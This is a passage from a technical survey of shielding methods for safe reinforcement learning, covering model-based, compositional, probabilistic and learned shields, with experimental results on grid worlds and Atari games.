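| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, agents committed a violation in 63% of training episodes and still committed many after training. The shielded agents committed none, which follows from the theorems because their shields were computed from correct models.

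The experiments also included agents that received the belief support as an extra input but could take any action. The support helped them learn but did not make them safe, because it shows where the agent may be, not where an action may lead. In one Obstacle run, a DQN agent could have been in either of two columns. It valued moving south at 784, more than any other move, so it moved south, hit a trap and lost 1,000. When the support contained only states in the second column, the agent valued the same move at −456. The gain in the first column had outweighed the danger in the second. In the same environment, a shielded agent that received only its observation did better than an unshielded agent that also received the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow.

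Shielding also sped up learning, largely because episodes no longer ended in early accidents. In Obstacle, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47. The shielded agent therefore had rewards to learn from at the start of training. Shielded agents still benefited from the belief support; without it, shielded REINFORCE needed roughly 2,000 episodes in Obstacle to learn to interpret its observations. In Evade, the shield raised the share of random runs that reached the door from about 1% to 8%, but it made little difference to performance because it rarely had to restrict the agent and the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway.

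A shield can lower the reward. In Refuel, the shielded rover turns back to recharge whenever it might run out of fuel, and it may need several attempts to get across. In episodes of only about 13 steps, an unshielded agent earned more by risking running out of fuel. This advantage disappeared in longer episodes.

Carr and colleagues tested whether agents can learn caution from a shield by removing it after 1,000 episodes. When they switched it off at once, the agents committed violations in nearly half of the remaining training episodes, because they had never experienced the consequences of the actions it had blocked. When they instead applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, violations dropped to 27. This was partly because the shield still intervened, but the trained agents also committed 5 violations instead of 502. Phasing out the shield gives up the guarantee,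 so Carr and colleagues suggest it for cases in which entering an AVOID state is unfortunate rather than critical.

### Splitting a large model into parts

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation needed for a shield by dividing the environment into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, each with its own smaller model. Each part also includes the states that the agent can reach by leaving it in one step. In that part's model, the agent stays in such a state forever, because the neighbouring part's model covers what happens next. The algorithm can compute the shields for all the parts in parallel. At run time, each shield receives the portion of the belief support in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

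The combined shield provably prevents every violation, provided that the parts together cover all states and each part accounts for the initial states inside it. So that the agent can also reach the goal, each part that doesn't contain it uses a substitute goal, which is to leave through an exit towards a part from which the agent can continue to the real one.

| Environment and grid size | States in the full model | Time for a single shield | Time for a compositional shield |
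|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a shield is to compute. A single shield for Obstacle, with 257 states, took four times as long to compute as one for Evade, with 10,368. In Obstacle, all the ordinary squares look the same to the agent, so there can be many more combinations of states that it cannot tell apart.

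The largest model for which Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu computed a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest listed for a compositional shield has 49,235. This is about a fivefold increase, smaller than the two orders of magnitude they report for the size of the environment. They also solved a larger version of Evade, but its size is unknown because the full model was too big to build.

Agents with compositional shields committed no violations. They reached the goal in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents without one. After training, agents with either kind of shield reached the goal in 95% of runs. The researchers divided each environment by hand along its natural symmetries. They suggest that an algorithm could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them, but they have not tested this.

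### Allowing some risk

A shield that checks only whether the agent can still meet the risk limit from now on can also let small risks add up. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, with a limit of 10% over four steps, such a shield allows an action with a 10% chance of a violation at every step, for a total risk of 34%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this by adding a risk allowance q to the state. With each action, the agent also assigns an allowance to each possible next state. The average of these allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed q, and no state may receive less than an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from there. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk then stays within the original limit both during and after training. Their largest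 test was a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states in the abstract model. The method requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and the agent must see the state.

Software for building shields has also become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning code. The user still has to supply the abstract model, a risk threshold and a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. For the MiniGridSafe grid worlds, the software generates the model automatically. TempestPy stores every state explicitly, which restricts it to small models.

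### When the model is wrong or missing

The four-square example used earlier to illustrate the belief update also shows how a shield can fail when its model omits a transition. Suppose the model leaves out the one move in ten that goes the wrong way. The agent starts on square 1, 2 or 4, moves east twice and never sees the goal on square 3. According to the faulty model, it can only be on square 4, so the shield permits any action that is safe there. The correct belief gives square 4 a probability of only 0.736. A later observation may reveal the error if no state in the tracked support could have produced it, but by then the agent may have acted on the wrong support.

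Adding every conceivable transition to the model protects against such omissions but makes the shield over-cautious, because it treats very rare events like common ones. With enough added transitions, no useful action remains. Even with a correct model, a shield can be over-cautious if it allows no risk. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid where wind pushed it off course 5% of the time. With a risk limit of zero, the drone took a long detour around the buildings. With limits of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, it flew between them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

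The theorems of Carr and colleagues also assume that the model is right about which observations each state can produce. Suppose an engineer models the original floor-panel sensor, which is right 80% of the time, as one that never misses a weak panel. The shield would then allow crossing after one "sound" reading, when the actual risk is 2.7%. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) covers sensors whose error rates are uncertain because they are estimated from limited data. It uses a range for each observation probability and computes which beliefs are possible within those ranges. One version, based on linear programming, covers every possible belief but requires a lot of computation. Another, based on sampling, requires less computation but may miss some beliefs. Both still need a finite model of the environment.

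Camera images are harder still, because updating the support requires knowing which states could have produced the current image. If the model includes every rare sensor error, almost any image could come from almost any state, and the support hardly ever shrinks. If it leaves those errors out, the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent that learned the Atari game Seaquest from screen images alone, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen supply and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator. A robot in the physical world has no simulator to read from, and its belief support can't be tracked unless someone has listed the possible states of its surroundings.

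## Labels on states in place of a model

He and colleagues do without a model supplied in advance. They treat the environment as a POMDP with an added labelling function,

L_φ: S → {safe, unsafe},

where S is the set of hidden states and φ is the safety specification. At each time step the function reports whether a violation has occurred, which means that φ does not hold. The agent's goal is to maximise its expected total reward while committing as few violations as possible.

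*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) had already used a function of the same form to mark unsafe states in video games, but its shield could also simulate an action's effects by running the game's emulator forward. He et al. kept the labelling function but did not use an emulator.

### Whether a label assumes less than a model

He and colleagues describe the label as a weaker assumption than an abstract model and compare it to a second reward function with only two possible values. This is reasonable because reinforcement learning already assumes that something computes a reward at every step, and a label is one more number of the same kind. When the state is visible, anyone who has an abstract model can also produce the labels, but the labelling function is not enough to recover the model. For example, the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues comes with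 an observer function that extracts the safety-relevant facts from each state, and these facts, together with the model, determine whether the specification still holds.

When the state is hidden, neither access to a model nor access to labels implies the other. The shield that Carr and colleagues built for POMDPs needs only the possible transitions and observations and a list of unsafe states, which an engineer can write down before training. A labelling function needs some way to check whether the hidden state is safe at every step of training. In the gas leak example, if the specification forbids explosions, an explosion is enough to produce the label. If it forbids entering a room that contains gas, someone has to put a gas detector in every room where the agent trains.

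Unlike a model, a label also contains no information about the dynamics (which actions lead where) and gives no advance warning of a violation. The label stays "safe" even when a violation has become inevitable, as on the conveyor belt described earlier.

In one of He and colleagues' test environments, a car earns more reward the closer it gets to the edge of a cliff. Suppose that braking fully reduces the car's speed by 1 before each move. A car travelling at speed 4 with 5.5 units of road left brakes as hard as it can, covers 3 units, then 2, then 1, and goes over the edge on the third move. The fall was inevitable from the start, but the four states are labelled "safe", "safe", "safe" and "unsafe". With a model, the backward search from the unsafe states would have excluded the first state before training. An agent that has only labels must infer the danger from sequences like this one.

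The delay between an action and the violation it causes can be much longer. Giacobbe and Kroening call a safety property shallow if the agent can always avoid a violation by acting differently at most 10 frames before it. Not overheating the gun in the game Assault is a shallow property, because the player only has to stop firing. In Bowling, a ball that misses every pin does so hundreds of frames after the throw.

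Learning from labels also requires the agent to visit unsafe states during training, which He and colleagues call a necessary sacrifice unless the agent can be trained on existing data first. In their simplest grid world, their agent committed an average of 1,262 violations while learning, whereas an agent whose shield could query the simulator committed none. However, the second agent's world model was worse at predicting what would happen over ten actions. He and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent had never been in an unsafe state and so could not represent one well. They judged the predictions by eye, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

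Rare dangers are the hardest to learn. An agent that crosses the floor panel only after three "sound" readings has a 1 in 577 chance of falling each time. If it crosses 500 different panels this way, it has a 42% chance of receiving only "safe" labels. Its data would then be the same as if the crossings carried no risk.

### Writing the label as a formula

Designers rarely label states one by one. They usually write a formula over simple facts about the state, and a program evaluates it at every step. For Seaquest, in which the player's submarine rescues divers, Goodall and Belardinelli use

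(surface ⇒ diver) ∧ ¬hit ∧ ¬out-of-oxygen.

Here ⇒ means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The submarine may therefore surface only with a diver on board, must not be hit, and must not run out of oxygen. The formula for Enduro, a racing game, is ¬crash-car. In this version of the setting, the agent receives the list of facts that are true in the current state and applies the formula itself. It could tell which rule it broke, but the algorithm uses only whether the whole formula holds.

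The labels depend on the choice of formula, and two papers by the same researchers use different formulas for Seaquest. The longer one, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), allows the submarine to surface in only three cases: it has a diver on board and its oxygen is below 16, its oxygen is below 4, or it is carrying six divers. The formula includes oxygen limits because surfacing too early makes the game harder than it has to be. Surfacing with one diver and an oxygen level of 20 is safe under the shorter formula and unsafe under the longer one. The reverse is true of surfacing with no diver and an oxygen level of 3. Giacobbe and Kroening, who wrote 43 properties for about 30 games, describe their choice as highly subjective. One of their properties for Bowling counts every throw that isn't a strike as unsafe.

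Some rules concern a sequence of states rather than a single state. He et al. write their rules in syntactically co-safe linear temporal logic, a language for statements that a finite run is enough to satisfy. It has operators for "next", "until" and "eventually" but none for "always". So they write "the agent must never enter a red square" as "the agent must not be in a red square until the episode ends".

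A technique called progression evaluates such formulas during the run. After each step, a program uses the current facts to rewrite the formula so that it contains only what still has to hold. If the episode has ended, the red-square formula becomes "true". If it has not ended and the agent is in a red square, the formula becomes "false" and the label is "unsafe". Otherwise the formula stays the same. This takes little computation, so designers who have the facts and the formula can get the labelling function with little extra work.

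With other formulas, the label depends on history as well as on the current state. The hot-water tank described earlier must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. Once the valve opens, the remaining formula includes the requirement that it stay open for the next two steps. Closing it after one second violates the rule, but closing it after ten seconds does not, even if the water level is the same. A function from states to labels can express this rule only if the state includes the remaining formula. The agent then has one more hidden quantity to track. He et al. did not test this case, since both of their specifications forbid a single kind of state until the episode ends.

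### When the agent receives the label

He and colleagues' method needs the label only during training. They store it with each observation, action and reward, and the world model learns to predict it from the observations and actions. The label is never an input to the model, so the trained agent uses its own predictions instead. Goodall and Belardinelli do the same with their Atari agents, whose shield uses a predicted cost when it checks an action. This suits a robot that trains in a laboratory with measuring equipment and then works somewhere without it.

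If the agent also receives the labels in use, they serve as extra observations, and a "safe" label removes every unsafe state from the belief. Suppose square 3 in the earlier example with four squares in a row is a trap instead of a goal, and the agent receives a label after each move. A "safe" label after the first move east then changes the belief exactly as failing to see the goal did. However, the agent has to take a one-in-three risk of landing in the trap to get this information.

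Seeing the label at every step also keeps the agent's belief support from mixing safe and unsafe states. The agent can then easily tell whether a violation has just occurred, but the label doesn't show whether the next action is safe. On the floor panel, the label adds nothing to the sensor readings until the agent steps forward.

Designers who plan to remove the label after training should keep it out of the policy's inputs from the start, because the policy may otherwise come to depend on information it will not have later.

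### Sources of labels and their errors

Most published experiments take their labels from a simulator, which makes the labels consistent and easy to produce. The full state of an Atari game consists mainly of 128 bytes of memory, while the agent sees only the screen. Giacobbe and Kroening computed their labels from the number of lives left, the rewards and the screen images, and Goodall and Belardinelli reused those labels. But when a label comes from the screen, the agent can see everything the label depends on. The same is true in He and colleagues' grid world, where the image shows the unsafe squares in red. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about dangers that don't appear in the observations.

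Outside a simulator, a robot could get its labels from extra sensors, such as a bumper that registers collisions or a ceiling camera that measures the distance to people. Even small error rates matter because violations are rare. Suppose a robot collides with something on one step in 2,000, and its bumper detects nine out of ten collisions but also triggers wrongly on one step in 1,000. Over 20,000 steps, the bumper would produce about 9 correct "unsafe" labels and 20 false ones, and would miss about one collision. The false labels would teach the agent to avoid harmless states, and the missed collision would teach it that a dangerous state is safe.

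People can also provide labels, though not for every step. Goodall and Belardinelli's agents took 10 million steps in each game, and a person labelling one state per second without a break would need almost four months to label them all. Their "expert labelling" is a function that someone defines once and a computer then applies.

Asking people to judge whole recordings is more realistic, but such judgements contain much less information. If a reviewer marks a run of 500 steps as safe, all 500 states are safe, but if the reviewer marks it as unsafe, we know only that at least one state is unsafe. Copying the unsafe label to every step could therefore mislabel 499 safe states. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) mentions a similar case, in which a car has hit a wall and the record shows that a mistake occurred on the way but not when, and leaves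 the problem to future research.

### A shield learned from past catastrophes

Shperberg and colleagues worked on learned shields at about the same time as He and colleagues but labelled pairs of states and actions. Their shield is a table of catastrophic pairs. When the agent takes a catastrophic action, the shield adds the pair to the table and blocks that action in that state from then on. The agent must therefore make each mistake once before the shield can prevent it. Several agents can share one table, so when one car in a fleet makes a mistake, the shield blocks it for all the others.

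Labels on actions solve the problem of late warnings because they mark the decision that made the accident unavoidable, but that decision is difficult to find. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is unsafe. The mistake is the action that led into the chain, however long before the accident. They assume that the agent receives the correct label immediately. They suggest that in practice a simulator could trace each accident backwards, or experts could investigate it, as they already do after plane crashes. Both options require some of the knowledge that state labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

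They tested the method in a grid world where some squares may contain lava. The agent cannot see the lava, but it receives a code for the current layout and knows where it is relative to the goal. This identifies the state in all but the rarest layouts, so the table can work as intended. Only the shielded agent found the best policy quickly and reliably. It never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Two especially cautious agents made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they hardly moved. Ten agents sharing a table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

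A table of recorded mistakes is of little use to a robot with a camera, which almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. Shperberg and colleagues propose training a classifier on these mistakes, which could recognise new dangers that resemble old ones. But the classifier can make errors, so the guarantee against repeating a mistake would no longer hold.

### Between a full model and a label

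Several methods need more than labels but less than an abstract model. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield needs labels and a simulator that it can run forward from the current state. Before each action, it tries every sequence of moves for a few steps and permits only actions after which all sequences remain safe. With a lookahead of three steps, it corrected every violated property that Giacobbe and Kroening considered simple. It does not protect against a violation that the current action makes inevitable but that occurs after the lookahead ends.

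*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, a program counts the outcomes of each action and keeps a range for each transition's probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from these ranges. Suppose the limit on risk is 20% and an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

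The cautious shield can keep itself from improving, because it treats untried actions like those known to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action on 5% of steps, including actions the shield would block. This helps the agent learn, but it means the shield cannot rule out violations during training.

In most of the five environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield computed from the true probabilities. In an environment where the agent flies close to a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive one. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose risk builds up over 100 steps. There, the final policy had a 40% chance of a violation with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, and no chance with a lookahead of 100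 or more.

The table compares what each approach assumes and what it guarantees in return.

| Starting point | What designers must provide | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model | All behaviour that matters for safety, and a reading of the relevant facts at each step | No violations in training or use, if the environment fits the model | Alshiekh and colleagues |
| Transition graph | All possible transitions and observations, without probabilities | Violations have probability zero even when the state is hidden, if the graph is right | Carr and colleagues |
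| Queryable simulator | A program that can run forward from the current state, and labels | No violation within the lookahead, if a safe action exists | Giacobbe and Kroening |
| Learned transition probabilities | The transition graph, a visible state and a set of safe states | Estimates approach the true risks with enough data, but violations can occur in training | Brorholt and colleagues |
| Label only | A label at each step of training | None early in training, and later only as far as the learned model is accurate | He and colleagues |

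Two other recent methods learn more of the environment but have additional requirements. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) present ProSh, which requires only a cost at each step, without a transition graph or simulator. The cost could be a safety label written as 0 or 1. ProSh gives the agent a risk budget and trains a network, the cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's proposed action probabilities would put the expected cost over budget, a shield raises the probability of the action with the lowest estimated cost until the expected total is within the budget.

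In the floor panel example, with a budget of 0.03 and correct estimates, ProSh would make the agent stay put about 90% of the time after a "weak" reading and let it cross otherwise. Limiting the expected future cost after every history gives the same result. However, the example treats the belief as the state, and ProSh was designed for agents that see the state.

The guarantee depends on the critic. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost is at most

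budget + 2Δ ÷ (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action, and γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. The cost limit in four of their six test environments was 10, so an error of that size would double what the theorem allows. In practice the method did much better than this worst case. Over three training runs per environment, its cost stayed below the limit throughout in two running tasks and after a few steps in two circling tasks. In the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost stayed mostly within the limit, but not every run did.

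In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns the dynamics, but designers supply a geometric description of the safe region, a backup policy, and a smaller region in which the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, a shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup policy then took over. The learned model, a Gaussian process, produces a range of likely states for each future step. The shield permits the action only if these ranges stay inside the safe region and the last one lies entirely within the smaller region. The agent sees every component of the state with a little noise, which is a much milder problem than not seeing some components at all.

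By the end of training, the shielded agents were committing no violations in any of ten tasks, though they had committed some early on, before the learned model was accurate. The result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows how much the method relies on the backup policy. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup policy kept the robot upright for the whole episode and the learned policy never controlled it.

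## Looking ahead in a learned model

An agent that can predict where its actions lead can reject unsafe ones before taking them. It can learn these predictions from labelled experience alone, and since 2021 researchers have used them to build shields. They started from a shield that needed no learning because it used a simulator.

### Trying out moves in a simulator

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues call their simulator-based shield bounded prescience shielding. Before each move, it uses the game's emulator to look ahead a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Their introduction describes a rule that allows an action only if every continuation is safe, but the formal definition requires just one safe continuation. If no action has a safe continuation, the shield leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

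The emulator's predictions are exact, so the shield is limited mainly by the computation needed to look further ahead. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there can be about 1.9 million sequences of five moves. The shield usually avoids most of this work by following the agent's own policy first and trying alternatives only if that policy leads to a violation. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the horizon.

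With a horizon of 5, the shield eliminated all violations of shallow properties by agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and IQN. It did much less for the harder properties. A missed throw in Bowling, for example, lies far beyond that horizon. The DQN agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the IQN agent violated 21.

### Latent shielding

He and colleagues replaced the emulator with a world model, an earlier version of Dreamer. They call the method latent shielding because the look-ahead takes place in the model's latent states. They added a violation predictor to the world model, a network that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. They trained it on the recorded labels, with extra weight on the rarer class. They trained the rest of the world model at the same time, so the labels also influence what the latent state contains.

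Before each action, the shield simulates several futures in the world model. Each one begins with the proposed action and continues with the agent's policy, plus random noise to cover more possibilities. The shield overrides the action if the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold. It then tests other actions until one passes, and picks one at random if none does.

Because the shield samples from the agent's own policy, it spends no time on moves the agent is unlikely to make. It simulated 20 futures of two steps each in a grid world with red squares to avoid, and 10 futures of six steps each in the cliff-driving task. A designer can decode the simulated futures into images to see why the shield intervened.

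With so few samples, the shield's decisions depend heavily on chance. By the end of training in the grid world, the threshold was 0.125, so the shield intervened if at least 3 of the 20 futures contained a violation. An action with a 20% risk of violation under the model would still pass about 21% of the time.

The shield can also interfere with its own training. If the violation predictor starts out classifying every state as unsafe, the shield keeps the agent from exploring and collecting the data that would correct the predictor. He and colleagues therefore introduce the shield gradually. In the grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, in every second until episode 30, and always on after that. In the cliff task, it started after 60 episodes. Over the first 100 episodes in the grid world, agents with this schedule consistently earned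 more reward than agents with a shield from the start. The comparison covers only reward, and the schedule leaves the agent unprotected in its first episodes, when it has learned the least.

The table compares results for latent shielding with those for no shield and for bounded prescience shielding, all averaged over five training runs. One version of the grid world had a fixed layout, and the other generated new layouts. In the cliff task, the car's controls sometimes stuck and repeated the previous action.

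| Environment | Training violations, no shield | Training violations, latent | Training violations, simulator | Test violations per episode, no shield | Test violations per episode, latent | Test violations per episode, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Grid, generated | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
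| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Latent shielding reduced test violations about sevenfold in both grid worlds, and shielded agents also earned more reward than unshielded ones. It reduced violations much less during training. With generated layouts, training violations fell by only 8%, less than the variation between runs. The agents also received a penalty for every violation and every override, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the shield itself.

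The results for the cliff task are closer. When the controls stuck half the time, latent shielding did about as well in testing as the simulator shield, which sampled 1,024 futures at every step. When they stuck only 10% of the time, even the unshielded agent had no violations in testing, and the latent shield's average reward was lower (8.57 compared with 10.76).

Neither task requires looking far ahead. A single move takes the agent into a red square, and a car that starts from rest on a 10-unit road can't go fast enough to need more than about five steps to stop. Neither shield would keep the agent off a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid 20 steps later.

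### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli extended the look-ahead in two 2023 papers. The first added a shield to DreamerV2 and tested it on two Atari games. The second used DreamerV3 instead, added theorems about learned models, and named the method approximate model-based shielding (AMBS).

AMBS turns the label into a cost of 0 for a safe state and C for an unsafe one, with C = 10 in the experiments. A network in the world model learns to predict this cost from the latent state. The predicted cost can be any number, whereas latent shielding's predictor outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". If the model predicts a violation but the timing is uncertain, it can spread the cost over several consecutive steps.

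The agent learns a task policy and a backup policy inside the world model. The task policy maximises reward, while the backup policy minimises expected cost and ignores reward. The backup policy takes over whenever the shield refuses an action. If designers already have a suitable backup policy, such as braking, they can use that instead of a learned one.

The world model's errors accumulate as it simulates further ahead, so AMBS simulates only 15 steps. It extends the horizon to 30 steps, about two seconds of play, with safety critics, which are networks that estimate the discounted future cost if the agent keeps following the task policy. AMBS trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because overestimating the cost would make the agent too cautious. Training treats a violation as the end of the run, so that an accurate estimate never exceeds C, however many violations would follow.

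The shield checks each proposed action as follows:

1. It simulates 512 futures that begin with the action and continue with the task policy.
2. For each future, it adds up the predicted discounted costs and replaces the cost of the last step with the lower critic estimate.
3. It counts the future as safe if the total is below γ²⁹ × C. With γ = 0.997 and C = 10, this is about 9.17, the discounted cost of a single violation at the end of the horizon.
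4. It accepts the action if the share of safe futures is at least 1 − Δ + ε, and otherwise lets the backup policy choose.

Here Δ is the risk that bounded safety allows, and ε is a margin for error in the estimate. If the estimate is within ε of the true probability, every accepted action satisfies bounded safety. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, at least 99% of the futures must be safe, so at most 5 of the 512 may fail. Designers could instead subtract the margin and accept an action when at least 81% of futures are safe. This would avoid refusing safe actions, but the shield would let through many dangerous ones.

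Unlike the sampled steps, the critics can miss violations that still depend on chance, because a critic's estimate is an average. A state that leads to a violation half the time has a value of about 5, well below the threshold of 9.17, so a simulated future that ends there counts as safe. If every simulated future ended in such a state, the shield would estimate the probability of safety at 100% when it was really 50%. The critics do detect violations that are almost certain by step 15, such as one at the end of a conveyor belt. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the cost test is correct for the simulated steps if the costs are exact. They describe the version with critics as similar but give no proof for it.

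### What the theorems require

Theorem 1 covers the ideal case, in which the agent sees the state and the shield can sample futures from the true environment. To estimate the probability of n safe steps to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

m ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

futures. The result follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the environment or the length of the horizon.

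Theorem 2 replaces the true environment with a learned model. It assumes that in every state, the model's distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε/n in total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The shield then needs

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) ÷ ε²

samples, four times as many, because part of the margin now has to cover the model's errors. The table applies both theorems to the published settings, with ε = 0.09 and a horizon of 30 steps.

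| | True environment (Theorem 1) | Learned model (Theorem 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence per check with 512 samples | 99.95% | 75% |
| Samples needed for 99% confidence | 328 | 1,309 |
| Largest permitted model error per step | none, since the shield samples the true environment | 0.003 |

Goodall and Belardinelli list a failure probability of 1% for 512 samples. They base this on a different bound that covers only overestimates of safety, which are the errors that let a dangerous action through.

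The floor panel shows how strict the settings are in practice. Suppose the world model is perfect, the task policy is about to cross, and the shield recognises every simulated fall.

| Readings so far | Risk in crossing | Expected falls in 512 futures | Chance that the shield allows crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 51 | practically zero |
| one "sound" | 2.7% | 14 | under 1% |
| two "sound" | 0.69% | 3.5 | about 85% |
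| three "sound" | 0.17% | 0.9 | over 99.9% |

Although Δ nominally allows a 10% risk, the shield almost always rejects a risk of 2.7%, because the margin uses up nine tenths of that allowance. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem if the model is accurate.

An inaccurate model is a much bigger problem. Suppose the model leaves out a danger that occurs with probability 0.003 at each step, which Theorem 2 permits. Over 30 steps, this danger adds up to a risk of 8.6%. If the model also correctly predicts another danger with a risk of 1.5%, the true risk is about 10%, but the shield's samples reflect only the 1.5%, and it accepts the action about 22% of the time. Taking more samples would not help, since they would all come from the same faulty model.

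Even an error of 0.003 is hard to achieve. Theorem 3 covers environments small enough for the agent to count how often each action leads to each state. It requires

m ≥ (|S|² ÷ α²) × ln(2|S||A| ÷ δ)

trials of each action the policy is likely to use in a given state, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and α is the permitted error. In a grid world, 4 can replace |S| because a move leads to at most four squares. With four actions, an error of 0.003 and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 14 million trials of each action in a single state. Fewer may be enough in practice, but each Atari agent's entire training run lasted only 10 million steps.

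Theorem 4 extends the argument to hidden states. Let b be the latent state, and suppose it retains everything the history reveals about the hidden state s, so that P(s | history) = P(s | b). Then

D(T(s′ | b), T̂(s′ | b)) ≤ D(T(b′ | b), T̂(b′ | b)),

where T is the true system, T̂ is the learned one, and D is total variation distance or any of a family of similar measures. The model's error in predicting the next hidden state is thus no larger than its error in predicting the next latent state. This is useful because the agent never sees the hidden state but can compare predicted latent states with those it computes after the next observation. Dreamer's training already reduces the difference between the two.

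The theorem doesn't establish that the difference is small enough. Training reduces the average error over the agent's past experience, whereas Theorem 2 requires a small error in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough, but a cautious agent visits those states least often. The assumption about the latent state is also strong, since training doesn't guarantee that the latent state retains the information the label depends on.

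### Results on Atari games

In the first of the two papers, the shield reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest. Unlike latent shielding, the method needed no punishment and no schedule for introducing the shield.

The second paper compared AMBS with four other agents on five games. One was DreamerV3 without a shield, and another was DreamerV3 with an adaptive penalty on cost. The other two, IQN and Rainbow, have no world model and did not use the labels. The table shows violations over 10 million steps of training.

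| Game | DreamerV3 | AMBS | DreamerV3 with adaptive penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

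AMBS committed fewer violations than unshielded DreamerV3 in every game, but the reduction ranged from 21% in Enduro to 97% in KungFuMaster. In Enduro, IQN and Rainbow, which have no safety mechanism, did better than AMBS. Goodall and Belardinelli don't know why, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to that game.

Shielding hardly reduced the agents' scores. AMBS matched unshielded DreamerV3 in DoubleDunk, came within two points of it in Enduro, and beat it in the other three games. In Seaquest, its best score was 145,550, compared with 4,860 for DreamerV3. The scores probably held up because the safety rules mostly forbid mistakes that also end the game or lose points, so the results provide little evidence about tasks in which safer behaviour earns less reward. All of these figures come from a single training run per agent and game, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

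The remaining violations also show how far the agents were from the conditions of the theorems. In Enduro, AMBS committed one violation every 76 steps on average, or about 0.4 in each window of 30 steps. Unless the violations came in long clusters, this is far above the 10% risk that the settings allow. The totals include early training, when the world model, critics and backup policy start from scratch and the shield guarantees very little. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting from existing data or expert demonstrations, but did not test this. Later violations could occur because the shield failed to predict the danger or because the backup policy failed to avoid it, and the published totals don't separate these cases.

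### Two policies fighting for control

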